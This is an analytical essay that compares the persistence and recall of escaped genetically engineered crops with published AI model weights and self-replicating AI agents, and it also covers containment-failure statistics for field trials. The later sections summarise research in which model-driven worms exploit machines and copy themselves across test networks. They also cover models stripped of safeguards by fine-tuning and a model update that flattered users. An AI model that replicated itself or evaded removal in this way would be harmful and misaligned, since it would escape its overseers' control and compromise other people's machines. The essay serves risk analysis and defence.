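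The change in traits is more informative. At the edges of 58 canola fields in 2021, the researchers found 52 plants with glufosinate tolerance only and five with glyphosate tolerance only. (The paper gives the second figure as 98.6 percent, evidently a misprint for 8.6.) The verges had changed in step with the fields. A population that mostly replaced itself would have changed more slowly. In a population of steady size with a growth factor of 0.9, about 31 percent of the 2021 plants would descend from those of 2010. With a growth factor of 0.5, only about one in 2,000 would. Most of the transgenic plants therefore probably came from recent spills, and most of them would disappear if the spills stopped.

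The plants without a transgene are harder to explain. They made up almost a quarter of the roadside sample, but every plant from the field edges had at least one transgene. Non-engineered canola covered only about 5 percent of the planted area, according to the latest published estimate. Some of the plants may have been Clearfield canola, whose herbicide tolerance does not come from genetic engineering and which the strips cannot detect, but growers planted little of it. The others could descend from canola that went feral before engineered varieties reached the United States in 1998, or from engineered plants whose offspring lost the gene. In either case, canola has probably been breeding outside the fields for some time.

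There are other signs of this. In 2010, 87 percent of the plants that the crews collected were budding or further along, while the crop in the fields was still putting out leaves, so the roadside plants had probably grown from seed shed the year before. In 2021 the crews found canola at ten places far from any canola field, transport route or processing plant, up from three in 2010. One population was in a national grassland and another was in a wildlife refuge. The plants beside streams were robust.

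The growth factor of North Dakota's canola therefore probably varies from place to place. It may be well below one on a dry roadside and close to one beside a stream. If so, ending the spills would eliminate most of the plants but not all of them.

Japan imports engineered canola but does not grow it commercially, so its roadside plants even more clearly depend on imported seed. Sohn and colleagues cite yearly counts along Route 51, which carries that seed inland from the port of Kashima. Researchers found 26 glyphosate-tolerant plants there in 2005, 8 in 2006 and 5 in 2007. They also found 9 glufosinate-tolerant plants in 2005 but none in the next two years. Roadworks probably removed many plants in 2007, and imports continued throughout, so the counts can't reliably show what happens when the supply ends.

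### StarLink, LL601 and Triffid

The supply did end for three engineered crops that had entered food and seed in places where they weren't approved. *The GM Contamination Register* (2014) tracks them through a database that two campaign groups, GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace, set up to record such incidents. The database counts each engineered line once per country per year, so a falling count can mean that less of the crop was present or that fewer people were testing for it.

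US regulators approved StarLink maize in 1998 for animal feed only. A coalition of campaign groups found it in American food in 2000. Its developer, Aventis, withdrew it from sale that autumn and paid for a buy-back of the year's harvest, and further efforts to recover seed followed. Six other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Egypt, reported StarLink in 2000 and 2001. It persisted in the United States until at least 2003, and researchers found it in food in Saudi Arabia as late as 2010.

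LL601 was a glufosinate-tolerant rice that Bayer stopped developing in 2001 and never sold. In August 2006, US authorities announced that it was in the previous year's harvest of ordinary rice, and by the end of the year it had turned up in 28 countries. Laboratories had no validated test for it until after the discovery, but once they had one, they could check both seed and cargoes. Arkansas, the largest rice-growing state, barred farmers from planting Cheniere, a variety that carried the gene. Reports of LL601 fell quickly over the next three years, and the last was in 2011.

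Regulators also fully approved LL601 in the United States after the announcement. Any that remained there was no longer unauthorised, so the lack of later American incidents is poor evidence that the rice had gone. The reports from importing countries are better evidence, because their rules had not changed.

Triffid, an engineered flax from a public research institution in Canada, shows that a recall can look complete when it is not. Canada and the United States approved it in the late 1990s, but nobody sold it for commercial planting. Canada cancelled its registration in 2001, and the people responsible believed they had found and destroyed all the seed. In September 2009, Germany detected engineered material in Canadian flax, and the material proved to be from Triffid. The gene had probably been in the seed supply for those eight years while nobody was looking for it.

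The second clean-up relied on testing. The Canadian industry encouraged farmers to grow only licensed varieties free of Triffid, and Triffid levels in Canadian flax fell. European countries accounted for 15 incidents in 2009, 8 in 2010 and 1 in 2011.

Traces of each crop lasted about ten years after its developer or regulator had given it up. The last recorded find of StarLink came ten years after its withdrawal, and the figure for the other two is also ten years if we count from 2001. We can't be certain that any of the three is extinct, since a few seeds in a barn would not appear in any database, but each had stopped being a regular problem for the people who traded the crop.

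### Chasing the bentgrass

The bentgrass campaign has lasted longer and targeted far fewer plants. Besides the Oregon fields, the trial included 34 hectares that Scotts and Monsanto grew for seed near Parma, in Canyon County, Idaho, a few miles from the Oregon border. The companies closed the Idaho sites and killed the remaining plants there in 2006, and Scotts staff kept checking the land between Parma and the Snake River, which forms the border.

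They missed the plants on the other side, in Malheur County, Oregon, where nobody had run a trial. In 2010 landowners there noticed that Roundup no longer killed the bentgrass in their ditches. Carol Mallory-Smith of Oregon State University identified it as the engineered kind, which surprised Scotts executives. According to a news report that GMWatch reposted as *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*, she said the plants were very large, had gone to seed, and had been growing there for at least two years.

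From 2011, contractors hired by Scotts sprayed other herbicides in spring and autumn. They could not use these herbicides in summer, when the ditches were full of water and the grass was flowering.

The work did reduce the number of plants. USDA APHIS's *The Scotts Company and Monsanto Company Petition* (2016), an environmental impact statement, gives the company's counts for spring 2015, after it had extended its surveys to all the irrigated land where the grass might establish:

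| County | Area surveyed | Plants found |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, Oregon | 34,900 hectares | 116 |
| Malheur, Oregon | 33,300 hectares | 478 |
| Canyon, Idaho | 4,300 hectares | 30 |

That is one plant for every 116 hectares. Scotts seems to have eradicated the grass on an island in the Snake River. It removed the plants found there in 2012 and kept checking, the ditch where they had grown was filled in, and the most recent surveys found none. USDA APHIS wrote that eradication had "proven elusive" everywhere else.

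The counts came from Scotts, the company with the most to gain from low numbers. According to High Country News, a magazine that covers the American West, Scotts refused to reveal where it had treated the grass, even to the Malheur County weed board. Outsiders therefore could not recheck the same ditches. The counts were also minimums, since they included only the plants that were found, and Scotts's surveys had missed healthy, seeding plants on the far side of a river.

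In October 2015 Scotts and Monsanto asked the government to stop regulating the grass. Writing for the companies in *Petition for the Determination of Nonregulated Status for Glyphosate Tolerant Creeping Bentgrass*, Harriman, Kendrick and Reding (2015) said the companies had "successfully managed" stray plants for ten years, but for about half of that time the companies had not known about the plants in Malheur County.

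The month before, Scotts had signed a ten-year agreement with the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The company promised never to sell the grass and to keep controlling it for three more years. After that, it had to give growers information and technical advice but no longer had to pay for the clean-up, which reportedly cost $250,000 a year. Sid Abel, the USDA official in charge, said the grass would never be eradicated in the affected counties but could be controlled, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*.

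In January 2017 the USDA stopped regulating the grass (USDA APHIS, 2017, *USDA Announces Deregulation of GE Creeping Bentgrass*). The law allowed the agency to refuse only if the grass was a "plant pest", a category meant for organisms that damage other plants, such as insects and parasites. The difficulty of removing the grass from ditches was not grounds for refusal. Abel said the agreement with Scotts remained in force (Ellis, 2017, *Deregulation of Roundup Ready bentgrass criticized*). Mallory-Smith called the deregulation "a total whitewash".

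Jerry Erstrom, a farmer who chaired the weed board, predicted in June 2016 that the grass would overrun the county within five years (Blue Mountain Eagle, 2016). The next two summers went better than he had expected. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency allowed growers and irrigation districts to spray Reckon, a glufosinate herbicide, over water during the growing season. Crews could now kill the grass before it set seed, and Scotts gave free containers of the herbicide to growers who had the plant.

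By July, Scotts researcher Danielle Posch told Ellis (2017) that the company was making "a tremendous dent" in the population. Two local farmers supported her account. Bruce Corn said he could hardly find the grass on his land any more. Dan Andersen thought it would become minor and manageable but did not expect it ever to disappear. The farmers are more credible than the company because the grass grew in their own ditches, although Andersen also co-chaired the group that worked with Scotts to control it.

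Erstrom's forecast has not been fairly tested either, because he worried mainly about what would happen once Scotts stopped. The company's duty to pay for control ended in the summer of 2018. High Country News reports that its duty to provide technical support ended in 2023, while the ten-year term that Abel described would have run until September 2025. After that, the agreement required nobody to look for the grass. Malheur County had classed it as a noxious weed in 2016, which leaves landowners responsible for removing it. The USDA promised to monitor the situation and to "encourage" Scotts if growers struggled to control the grass, but it had no power to compel the company.

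The formula's result depends heavily on the growth factor of the grass when crews leave it alone, which nobody has published. If the 624 plants that Scotts found in 2015 were left uncontrolled for ten years, there would be about 220 at a growth factor of 0.9 and about 8,600 at 1.3. These figures are rough because bentgrass is perennial and spreads by its stems as well as by seed, but they explain how the company and its critics could disagree about the future based on the same low count. In these circumstances, a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the grass had gone.

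### What made recall possible

Maize, rice and flax are annual crops, and almost every plant in next year's field grows from seed that a farmer decides to sow. People therefore largely control the growth factor of an unwanted gene in the seed supply, and they can bring it close to zero by sowing something else. Bentgrass in a canal needs only water and bare mud, so it can spread without anyone sowing it.

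How easily farmers can change what they sow depends on where they get their seed. Most maize growers in the United States buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed companies can test the parent lines before crossing them. One clean batch of parents can then replace the seed on thousands of farms. Mexican farmers who save and exchange landrace seed have no central source where it can be tested and replaced. This is one reason *The GM Contamination Register* predicts that transgenes will be harder to remove in Mexico.

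Engineered papaya in Thailand also persisted after the government tried to destroy it. A government research station that was developing virus-resistant papaya also sold ordinary seed to farmers, and some of that seed turned out to be engineered. In 2004 the government ordered every engineered papaya plant destroyed, including those in the field trial. The next year the papaya turned up in more regions, and European inspectors were still finding it in Thai exports in 2013.

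None of this works without a test, and eight years were lost with Triffid for lack of one. But even with a test, finding the plants is difficult. A test strip can identify the bentgrass from a crushed leaf within minutes, and North Dakota's crews used similar strips on canola, but someone has to walk the ditches to find plants to test. Shipped rice is easier to check because a laboratory can sample a shipload at the dock.

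An escaped gene can persist in wild relatives after the crop is gone. Maize has no wild relatives in the American Midwest. In the American South, a weedy red rice of the same species grows in rice fields, but rice mostly fertilises itself and so seldom passes genes on. Ordinary bentgrass and redtop grew all around the engineered bentgrass, and Mallory-Smith told High Country News that its hybrids look nothing like bentgrass, so crews will probably overlook them.

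Removing an escaped transgene also requires someone willing to pay for it. Exporters of rice and flax faced buyers who would reject a contaminated cargo, and *The GM Contamination Register* predicts that internationally traded crops will attract the most effort for that reason. Nobody buys the grass that grows in irrigation ditches, and although farmers feared it would get into their hay and seed exports, it had caused no export problems by 2018.

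StarLink, LL601 and Triffid had nearly all of these advantages and the bentgrass had almost none, so we cannot tell from these four cases which advantage matters most. Bt63, an insect-resistant rice from China, was also an annual crop, a test could detect it, and its customers were angry. The European Union imposed emergency controls on Chinese rice products in 2008 and tightened them in 2011, but inspectors still found Bt63 every year until at least 2013. More testing may have kept the number of reports up, but Bt63 also started differently from LL601. In 2005 Greenpeace had found people illegally selling and growing it in Hubei province, and European inspectors who could turn back shipments had no way to stop people there from planting it again.

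## How do published model weights and self-spreading agents compare?

Published model weights are much like Bt63 rice. Officials or hosting sites can block one channel, but people outside their reach can keep making copies. A self-spreading agent is closer to a weed because it would not need people to copy it.

### What happens to a model after publication

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 120 billion parameters, and posted the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts its downloads at more than 3 million a month. In mid-March 2026, seven months after release, OpenAI's page for the model listed 4,624,125 downloads for the previous month.

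Neither figure measures how many copies exist or how many people use them, because the counter records requests for files. A server that downloads the model again at each restart adds to the total every time, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines may add only one. Like a count of seeds falling off lorries, a download count measures arrivals, and the existing population could be much larger or smaller.

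OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* is easy to copy. Its repository holds 196 GB of files, which take about 26 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, and OpenAI cannot revoke that permission.

Many people also convert models to suit their own software. An account called 66ton99 offers a version of gpt-oss-120b for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its computers. The uploader made it from a file published by LM Studio, an app for running models at home, and that file was a conversion of OpenAI's original. The MLX version had only 479 downloads in a month, but it would stay online if OpenAI deleted the original.

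Other people train a published model further and release the result, which someone else may then modify again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, attributes 7 percent of downloads to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. Casper and colleagues report that people have tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

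Counts of modified versions are probably too low. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open language models, identifies these versions by a tag in which the uploader names the parent model, so it would miss a model whose uploader left the tag blank. It also leaves out versions with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone has only repackaged for local use, so the MLX conversion would not count. These rules are sensible for measuring who builds on whose work, but anyone planning a recall would need to find the omitted copies too.

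Compression lets a model run on cheaper machines. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A billion weights need 2 GB at 16 bits each and 0.5 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b already compressed, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, according to *openai/gpt-oss-120b*, an entry in Accenture's catalogue of models for software developers. People who use a product built with a model from such a catalogue may never learn which model it uses.

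Much smaller models fit on household hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a 768 MB version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The model correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but it also tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

### What a takedown achieves

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way.

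OpenAI could still delete the model from Hugging Face. That would break the standard download commands and interrupt servers that fetch the files each time they start. Casper and colleagues accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible. But people would keep the copies they already have, as with LLaMA.

Other sources would also remain. Someone has reproduced the model's page on cnb.cool, another hosting site, including OpenAI's instructions for getting the model through LM Studio and a similar program, Ollama. Each of these services could remove its own copy, but somebody would have to persuade each of them. Copyright would be little help, because OpenAI has given everyone permanent permission to copy the model. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because its licence restricted them.

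That may change for newer models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that licences with acceptable-use policies are replacing fully open ones. A developer that uses such a licence has legal grounds to act against a user who breaks its terms, if it can identify the user.

A takedown therefore mainly reduces the number of new users. People who keep using the model will tend to have a particular reason to, such as wanting a version without safeguards.

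### Weights and transgenes, property by property

| | Transgene | Published weights | Self-spreading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The gene stays the same, but crossing replaces the plant around it | Exact, unless someone converts or retrains the model | Exact, though the agent's notes and tools may change |
| Cause of spread | Reproduction, and people who move seed | People's decisions | The agent's own copying |
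| Requirements | Suitable habitat and, for crossing, a compatible mate | Memory and processors | Machines that it can both enter and run on |
| Change over time | Selection can make the gene more or less common | Newer models displace it, while users may improve it | Both, and copies may pass on what they have learned |
| Attitude of the host | Farmers often want it gone | The user chose it | The machine's owner wants it gone |

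Crossing with wild plants quickly dilutes a crop's genome. A hybrid between a crop and a wild plant gets half its genome from the crop, and each further cross with wild plants halves that share on average. After five further crosses, it is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. If the transgene is still present, it is in an almost entirely wild plant, where its effects may be hard to predict, as they were in Mexico's cotton. Copying model weights does not dilute them, so the thousandth copy of gpt-oss-120b is a complete model, exactly as capable as the first.

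Model weights are often no easier to trace than genes, even though they can be copied exactly. A hosting site can recognise an identical file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and so does converting the file to another format, so the site can no longer match it. A transgene keeps its DNA sequence through every cross, so the same tests worked on Oregon's bentgrass and on its hybrids with redtop. Researchers can often tell that two models are related by comparing their weights statistically, but they need both files, and someone who runs a modified model behind a website reveals only its answers.

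Model weights spread by human choice, so a file on a disk doesn't multiply until somebody copies it. In this respect weights are more like StarLink maize or LL601 rice than like bentgrass in a canal, although a developer trying to recall them could expect far less help from the people who hold copies.

Weights can also remain viable for longer than seed. Canola seed in the soil dies within about 15 years, but a file with a good backup loses nothing in storage. A model that nobody uses any more may therefore come back into use whenever someone finds a purpose for it.

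Computing power limits where a model can run. Few households own a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. But unlike bentgrass's need for wet ground, this limit loosens over time as memory gets cheaper and people find better ways to compress models.

Obsolescence works in the opposite direction, because most users move to a better model when one appears, without any recall. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a given set of weights to fall out of use. But the old model can still do everything it could do at release. A spammer for whom LLaMA was good enough in 2023 has no need to upgrade unless spam filters have improved. For judging misuse, it is therefore much more useful to compare an old model with current defences than with current models.

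### How fixed weights become more capable

The transgene in Oregon's bentgrass did not change after 2003, but it became more useful to the grass wherever people sprayed glyphosate. A set of weights can likewise gain abilities from its surroundings.

The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer. Users of gpt-oss-120b can choose how much it reasons before it answers, and the highest setting gives more detailed analysis from the same weights.

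Better software around the model, called a harness or scaffolding, can help even more. It may let the model search for information, use other programs and keep a record of what it has tried. Earlier evaluations found that models small enough to run on a single graphics processor were too weak to be a serious cybersecurity threat. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that these models reasoned well enough but lacked specialist knowledge, which a harness can supply. In their experiments, such a model exploited three vulnerabilities that became public after its training ended.

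This is a problem for any developer that tests a model before deciding whether to publish it. In later years, users will run the model with tools that didn't exist when it was tested. Tools can presumably improve a weak model only so much, but the developer can't find that limit by testing with today's tools.

Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights themselves. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b can be fine-tuned on one server with Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on consumer hardware. This costs far less than the original training, so a hobbyist can produce a modified version as easily as a company can.

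### Distillation

A capability can also spread without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer collects a large set of questions and records the answers of one model, the teacher. The developer then adjusts the weights of a second model, the student, until it tends to give similar answers.

If the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word are available, the student can learn from those as well. Training then reduces the quantity

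−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the teacher gives to the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all possible words. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and "no" 20 percent. A student that gives each 50 percent scores 0.69. Its score falls to 0.50 when its probabilities match the teacher's, and no other probabilities give a lower score. When only the text of the answers is available, the student learns to make that text more probable.

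Stanford's Alpaca spread capability through both reused weights and model outputs. The researchers started with Meta's LLaMA weights and trained them on about 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model whose own weights never left the company. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used answers from its large R1 model to train six smaller ones, and published those too.

A student model contains none of the teacher's weights, so a search for copies of the teacher would miss it, and deleting every copy of the teacher would leave the student running. The closest parallel among the crops is Clearfield canola, whose herbicide tolerance the test strips in North Dakota could not detect.

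Distillation has limits. The student learns mostly what the questions cover, and a small student usually falls short of a large teacher. The owner of a closed teacher can also look for and block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but nobody can do this once the teacher's weights are public.

### Experiments with self-spreading agents

Evidence from 2025 suggested that AI systems could not yet replicate on their own. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. They concluded that none was a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the individual steps and were improving rapidly.

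By June 2026, Guan and colleagues had built a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) controlled by an open-weight model. They tested it on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and internet-connected devices. They gave the machines common security flaws and ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without directing the worm.

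| Average result per run | |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines on which the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 |
| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 (62% of the network) |
| Generations of copies | 5.1 (7 at most) |

(The paper gives the share of machines exploited as 73.8 percent of the network. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent, and 73.8 percent is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.)

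Going from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling every 1.6 days on average. We can't apply that rate to the internet, where the proportion of vulnerable machines is unknown and probably much lower than on a network built to be vulnerable. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and built in features to limit its spread, which a criminal would not do.

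Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, posted on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as TV boxes. They estimate that a population of these copies would double in a matter of days. It would be hard to shut down because no central machine would control it.

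In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the team split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The split model produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

The test of spread used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the steps but not complete the whole sequence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). With so few trials, GLM-5.2's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 99 percent.

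The setup also made the task easier for the model. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the copying from a separate server.

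Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication. He has a strong point about replication, because the model that made the decisions did not copy itself to the devices, and switching off its server would have ended the spread. This objection applies much less to Guan and colleagues' worm, which ran its model on machines it had taken over. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI systems can complete the full cycle of copying in easy conditions, but neither measures how often they would succeed against ordinary defences.

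Zhou and Freeman give a rough estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. One result also suggests that a population of agents could improve without any change to its weights. When small models could leave notes for later copies, their success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Plants cannot pass on learning this way, and a gene that helps its carriers spreads only through their offspring, over many seasons.

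No public report has documented an AI agent of this kind spreading outside a laboratory. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote in October that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". A small or well-hidden outbreak could have gone unnoticed, but nothing suggests one has.

An agent could also spread without carrying any weights. The essay *personality self replicators* considers agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, in which text files of about 50 KB define the agent and a model hosted elsewhere does the reasoning. Those files are about four million times smaller than the gpt-oss-120b repository, so they are far easier to copy. But the agent stops working if the company hosting the model cuts off its access. It would be hard to recall only if it could switch to another host, which is easier with open weights because many companies can host the same model.

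### Whether the copies die out

Suppose a self-spreading agent doubles in number every three days. If nobody intervenes, one copy becomes 2^(*t*/3) copies after *t* days. That is 2^10 = 1,024 copies after 30 days, about a million after 60 and about a billion after 90, although growth would slow at some point as the agent ran short of vulnerable machines.

Removal changes the result completely. Doubling every three days means that each copy makes new ones at a rate of ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 a day. If a copy survives for *L* days on average before someone finds and removes it, the growth factor is

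*R* = 0.23 × *L*

which equals one when *L* is about 4.3 days. The average must include the time it takes to notice the copy as well as the time it takes to delete it.

| Average life of a copy | Growth factor | Expected copies after 30 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | 1,024 |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 51 |
| 4.3 days | 1 | 1 |
| 3 days | 0.7 | 0.05 |

These are averages, and luck matters a lot while there are few copies. If rates are constant and the growth factor *R* is above one, an outbreak that starts with a single copy has a 1/*R* chance of eventually dying out by itself. For a growth factor of 2.3, that is 43 percent. If the outbreak starts with five copies, the chance falls to 0.43^5, or about 1.5 percent.

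Starting early also shortens the clean-up. If defenders begin on day 30, when there are 1,024 copies, and reduce the average life to three days, about 48 copies remain a month later and two a month after that. If they begin on day 15, when there are only 32 copies, one or two remain after a month.

Patching, or repairing the software flaws that let the agent in, slows the agent's copying. If patches close off half of the machines that each copy would otherwise have reached, the doubling time rises from three days to six. One copy then becomes 32 in a month instead of 1,024, and the population grows only if defenders take more than 8.7 days to remove each copy. Patching also protects cleaned machines from reinfection.

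A patch is less effective against an agent that can look for another way in. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues point out that fixing one flaw stops a traditional worm of that kind but closes only one of the routes open to theirs. Even partial patching slows the worm's growth and gives defenders more time, so the title of Page's (2026) article on the study, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, goes too far.

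Disconnecting a machine immediately stops it from making further copies, even before anyone has cleaned it. It can also disable copies on other machines. In the Guan experiment, copies on weak devices depended on more powerful machines to run the model, so disconnecting one powerful machine could disable the copies on several weak devices.

The average life of a copy hides large differences between machines. Suppose 90 percent of new copies land on office computers, where staff remove them within two days, and 10 percent land on TV boxes, where they last 100 days because nobody checks. The average life is then 11.8 days and the growth factor 2.7. Even if office staff removed every copy instantly, the TV boxes alone would keep the growth factor at 2.3. A company can order its staff to clean its computers, but the owner of a TV box that still plays films has little reason to check it.

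## How often has containment failed?

Nobody knows how often engineered crops have escaped from containment. The best American figures show that inspectors found violations in about 2 to 4 percent of the field trials they checked, but not every violation lets a transgene escape, and transgenes can also escape from trials that follow the rules. For AI, one company has published enough to calculate a containment failure rate, but only for tests of its models' hacking ability.

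### What a failure rate needs

To state a failure rate, we need a definition of failure, a count of failures, a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened, and the chance that somebody notices one. If each of *N* trials has a chance *p* of failing, and people notice a share *d* of the failures, the expected number on record is

*N* × *p* × *d*

Ten recorded failures in 1,000 trials mean a failure rate of 1 percent if people notice every failure, and 10 percent if they notice one in ten. Most published figures don't include the number of trials, and almost none includes the share of failures that people notice.

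The failure rate depends just as much on how failure is defined. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005) describes a federal rule that engineered seed must travel in double metal containers. The auditors checked 199 shipments. None used metal, and only six had an exemption, so 97 percent broke the rule. If failure means spilled seed, however, the rate for the same shipments could be zero, because a bag that arrives intact has released nothing.

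### The American field trials

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) lists every known case up to September 2008 in which a regulated engineered crop got into the American food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it.

| Year | Crop | Cause | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | StarLink maize | Cross-pollination, and mixing after harvest | Outside testers |
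| 2002 | ProdiGene maize | Cross-pollination and volunteers | Government inspectors |
| 2004 | Bt10 maize | Misidentified seed | Outside testers |
| 2006 | LL601 rice | Not determined | Outside testers |
| 2006 | LL604 rice | Not determined | Outside testers |
| 2008 | Event 32 maize | Still under investigation | The developer |

Outsiders with no duty to look found four of the six releases. We can't calculate a failure rate for trials from this list, partly because one of the six, StarLink, was already on sale as animal feed when it reached people's food. The list also leaves out escapes into the wild, and GAO describes the total number of unauthorised releases as unknown.

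USDA's broader count recorded 712 violations or possible violations of its rules from January 2003 to August 2007, and 98 of them could have meant a release into the environment. Animals were involved in 33 of those, for instance by getting into a plot or eating the crop. Another 21 concerned isolation distances or the control of flowering, and 17 concerned the weather. In 16 cases, seeds or other plant parts had moved out of the plot. The remaining 11 involved plants that persisted or produced offspring.

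The same table gives 6,983 permits and notifications for the period. A developer files a notification for a familiar type of crop and needs a permit for a riskier one, such as a plant that makes a drug. Dividing 98 by 6,983 would not give a reliable rate, because the total probably also includes permits and notifications for importing seed and moving it between states. The Inspector General counted 959 approved applications for field trials in 2004, and at that pace the whole period would have had only about 4,500.

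Other mismatches affect the count in both directions. Developers never planted some approved trials, and a single approval could cover many fields. By 2005, USDA had approved more than 10,600 applications for over 49,300 sites. One incident could also appear in the table several times. GAO reports that USDA handled 320 incidents from 2003 to 2007, fewer than half the number of violations.

In fiscal years 2005 to 2007, USDA inspected trials under 489 permits and found 18 out of compliance, or 3.7 percent. It also made 754 inspections of trials under notifications and found 17 violations, or 2.3 percent. The agency chose the notification trials partly by their size and the developer's past record, so it might have found fewer violations in a random sample.

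These figures are still a poor measure of escapes. Inspectors read the records, looked at the field and interviewed staff, but they did not routinely test nearby plants, so a plot could pass every inspection even if its pollen had spread. Officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to develop genetic tests for those plants.

Developers themselves reported most of the violations that USDA learned about, as the rules required. This is some evidence that companies took the duty seriously, but it also means that the record depends on what they noticed and chose to report. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once fined a company $72,000 for failing to immediately report a test result that suggested an escape in Hawaii, even though later tests showed that the result was wrong. Such fines encourage companies to report signs of escape that they find, but don't address escapes that they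 never look for.

The EPA's records are less complete. It left most inspections of insect-killing crop trials to the states, which did not treat them as a priority, and it did not track how many inspections the states made.

### Visits to 91 sites

Auditors from USDA's Office of Inspector General, which is independent of the department's programmes, visited 91 trial sites in 22 states and found 13 instances of noncompliance at 11 of them.

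The auditors found violations at 12 percent of the 91 sites they visited, several times the rate that USDA's inspectors found a few years later. The auditors may have looked harder or counted smaller faults, and the agency may have improved in the meantime. The 12 percent is not an estimate for the whole country. The auditors thought they had seen relatively few violations and were more worried about how little the agency knew.

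APHIS, the USDA agency that oversees the trials, did not always know where the trials were. For some, it had only the state and county. Two large harvests of drug-making crops were stored at trial sites for over a year without the agency's knowledge. At another drug-crop site, a violation went unnoticed because inspectors had skipped the visits due after harvest.

APHIS also lost track of violations it could have counted. The audit found 15, including two at sites the auditors had not visited. The agency already had enough information to act on 11 of them, but none of those were in its database of infractions in December 2003.

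APHIS's website advertised a noncompliance rate of 1.6 percent. The USDA Office of Inspector General objected that APHIS had divided the number of violations by all 7,402 authorisations, including those for fields that nobody planted. If developers had planted under only half of those authorisations, the same violations would have given a rate of 3.2 percent. Dividing by the number of fields checked would have raised the rate further.

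By November 2005, APHIS had carried out or started on 23 of the 28 recommendations, and it was moving to require the coordinates of planted fields. But it refused to collect developers' written containment plans for trials under notifications, which made up about 97 percent of the trials approved in 2004.

GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) covers crops already approved for sale. It leaves the trials to another Inspector General's audit, from September 2015, so it does not update the trial figures. GAO found that USDA had little data on unintended mixing between approved GM crops and non-GM crops. A 2014 USDA survey asked organic farmers about mixing and found that their losses were very small. USDA had no similar data for farmers who sell non-GM grain without organic certification, although they farm much more land than organic farmers.

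### Counting finds around the world

The database behind *The GM Contamination Register* listed 396 incidents in 63 countries from 1997 to the end of 2013. The campaign groups GeneWatch UK and Greenpeace started it in 2005 and later added incidents from earlier years.

The campaigners who run the database follow fairly strict rules, which should limit exaggeration. When a campaign group reports a find, they ask for DNA results from an accredited method, and they exclude finds that rest only on protein tests. They remove an incident if someone casts reasonable doubt on it. About 60 percent of the entries come from the European Union's alert system for food and feed, which governments run.

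The larger problem is that incident counts depend on where people look. Germany, the United States, France and the United Kingdom have the most recorded incidents, but the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada grew the most GM crops. *The GM Contamination Register* attributes the European numbers to routine monitoring rather than to more contamination. Cotton incidents may also be undercounted. Ninety percent of American cotton was GM in 2013, but cotton accounts for under 4 percent of recorded incidents, perhaps because the European alert system covers only food and feed.

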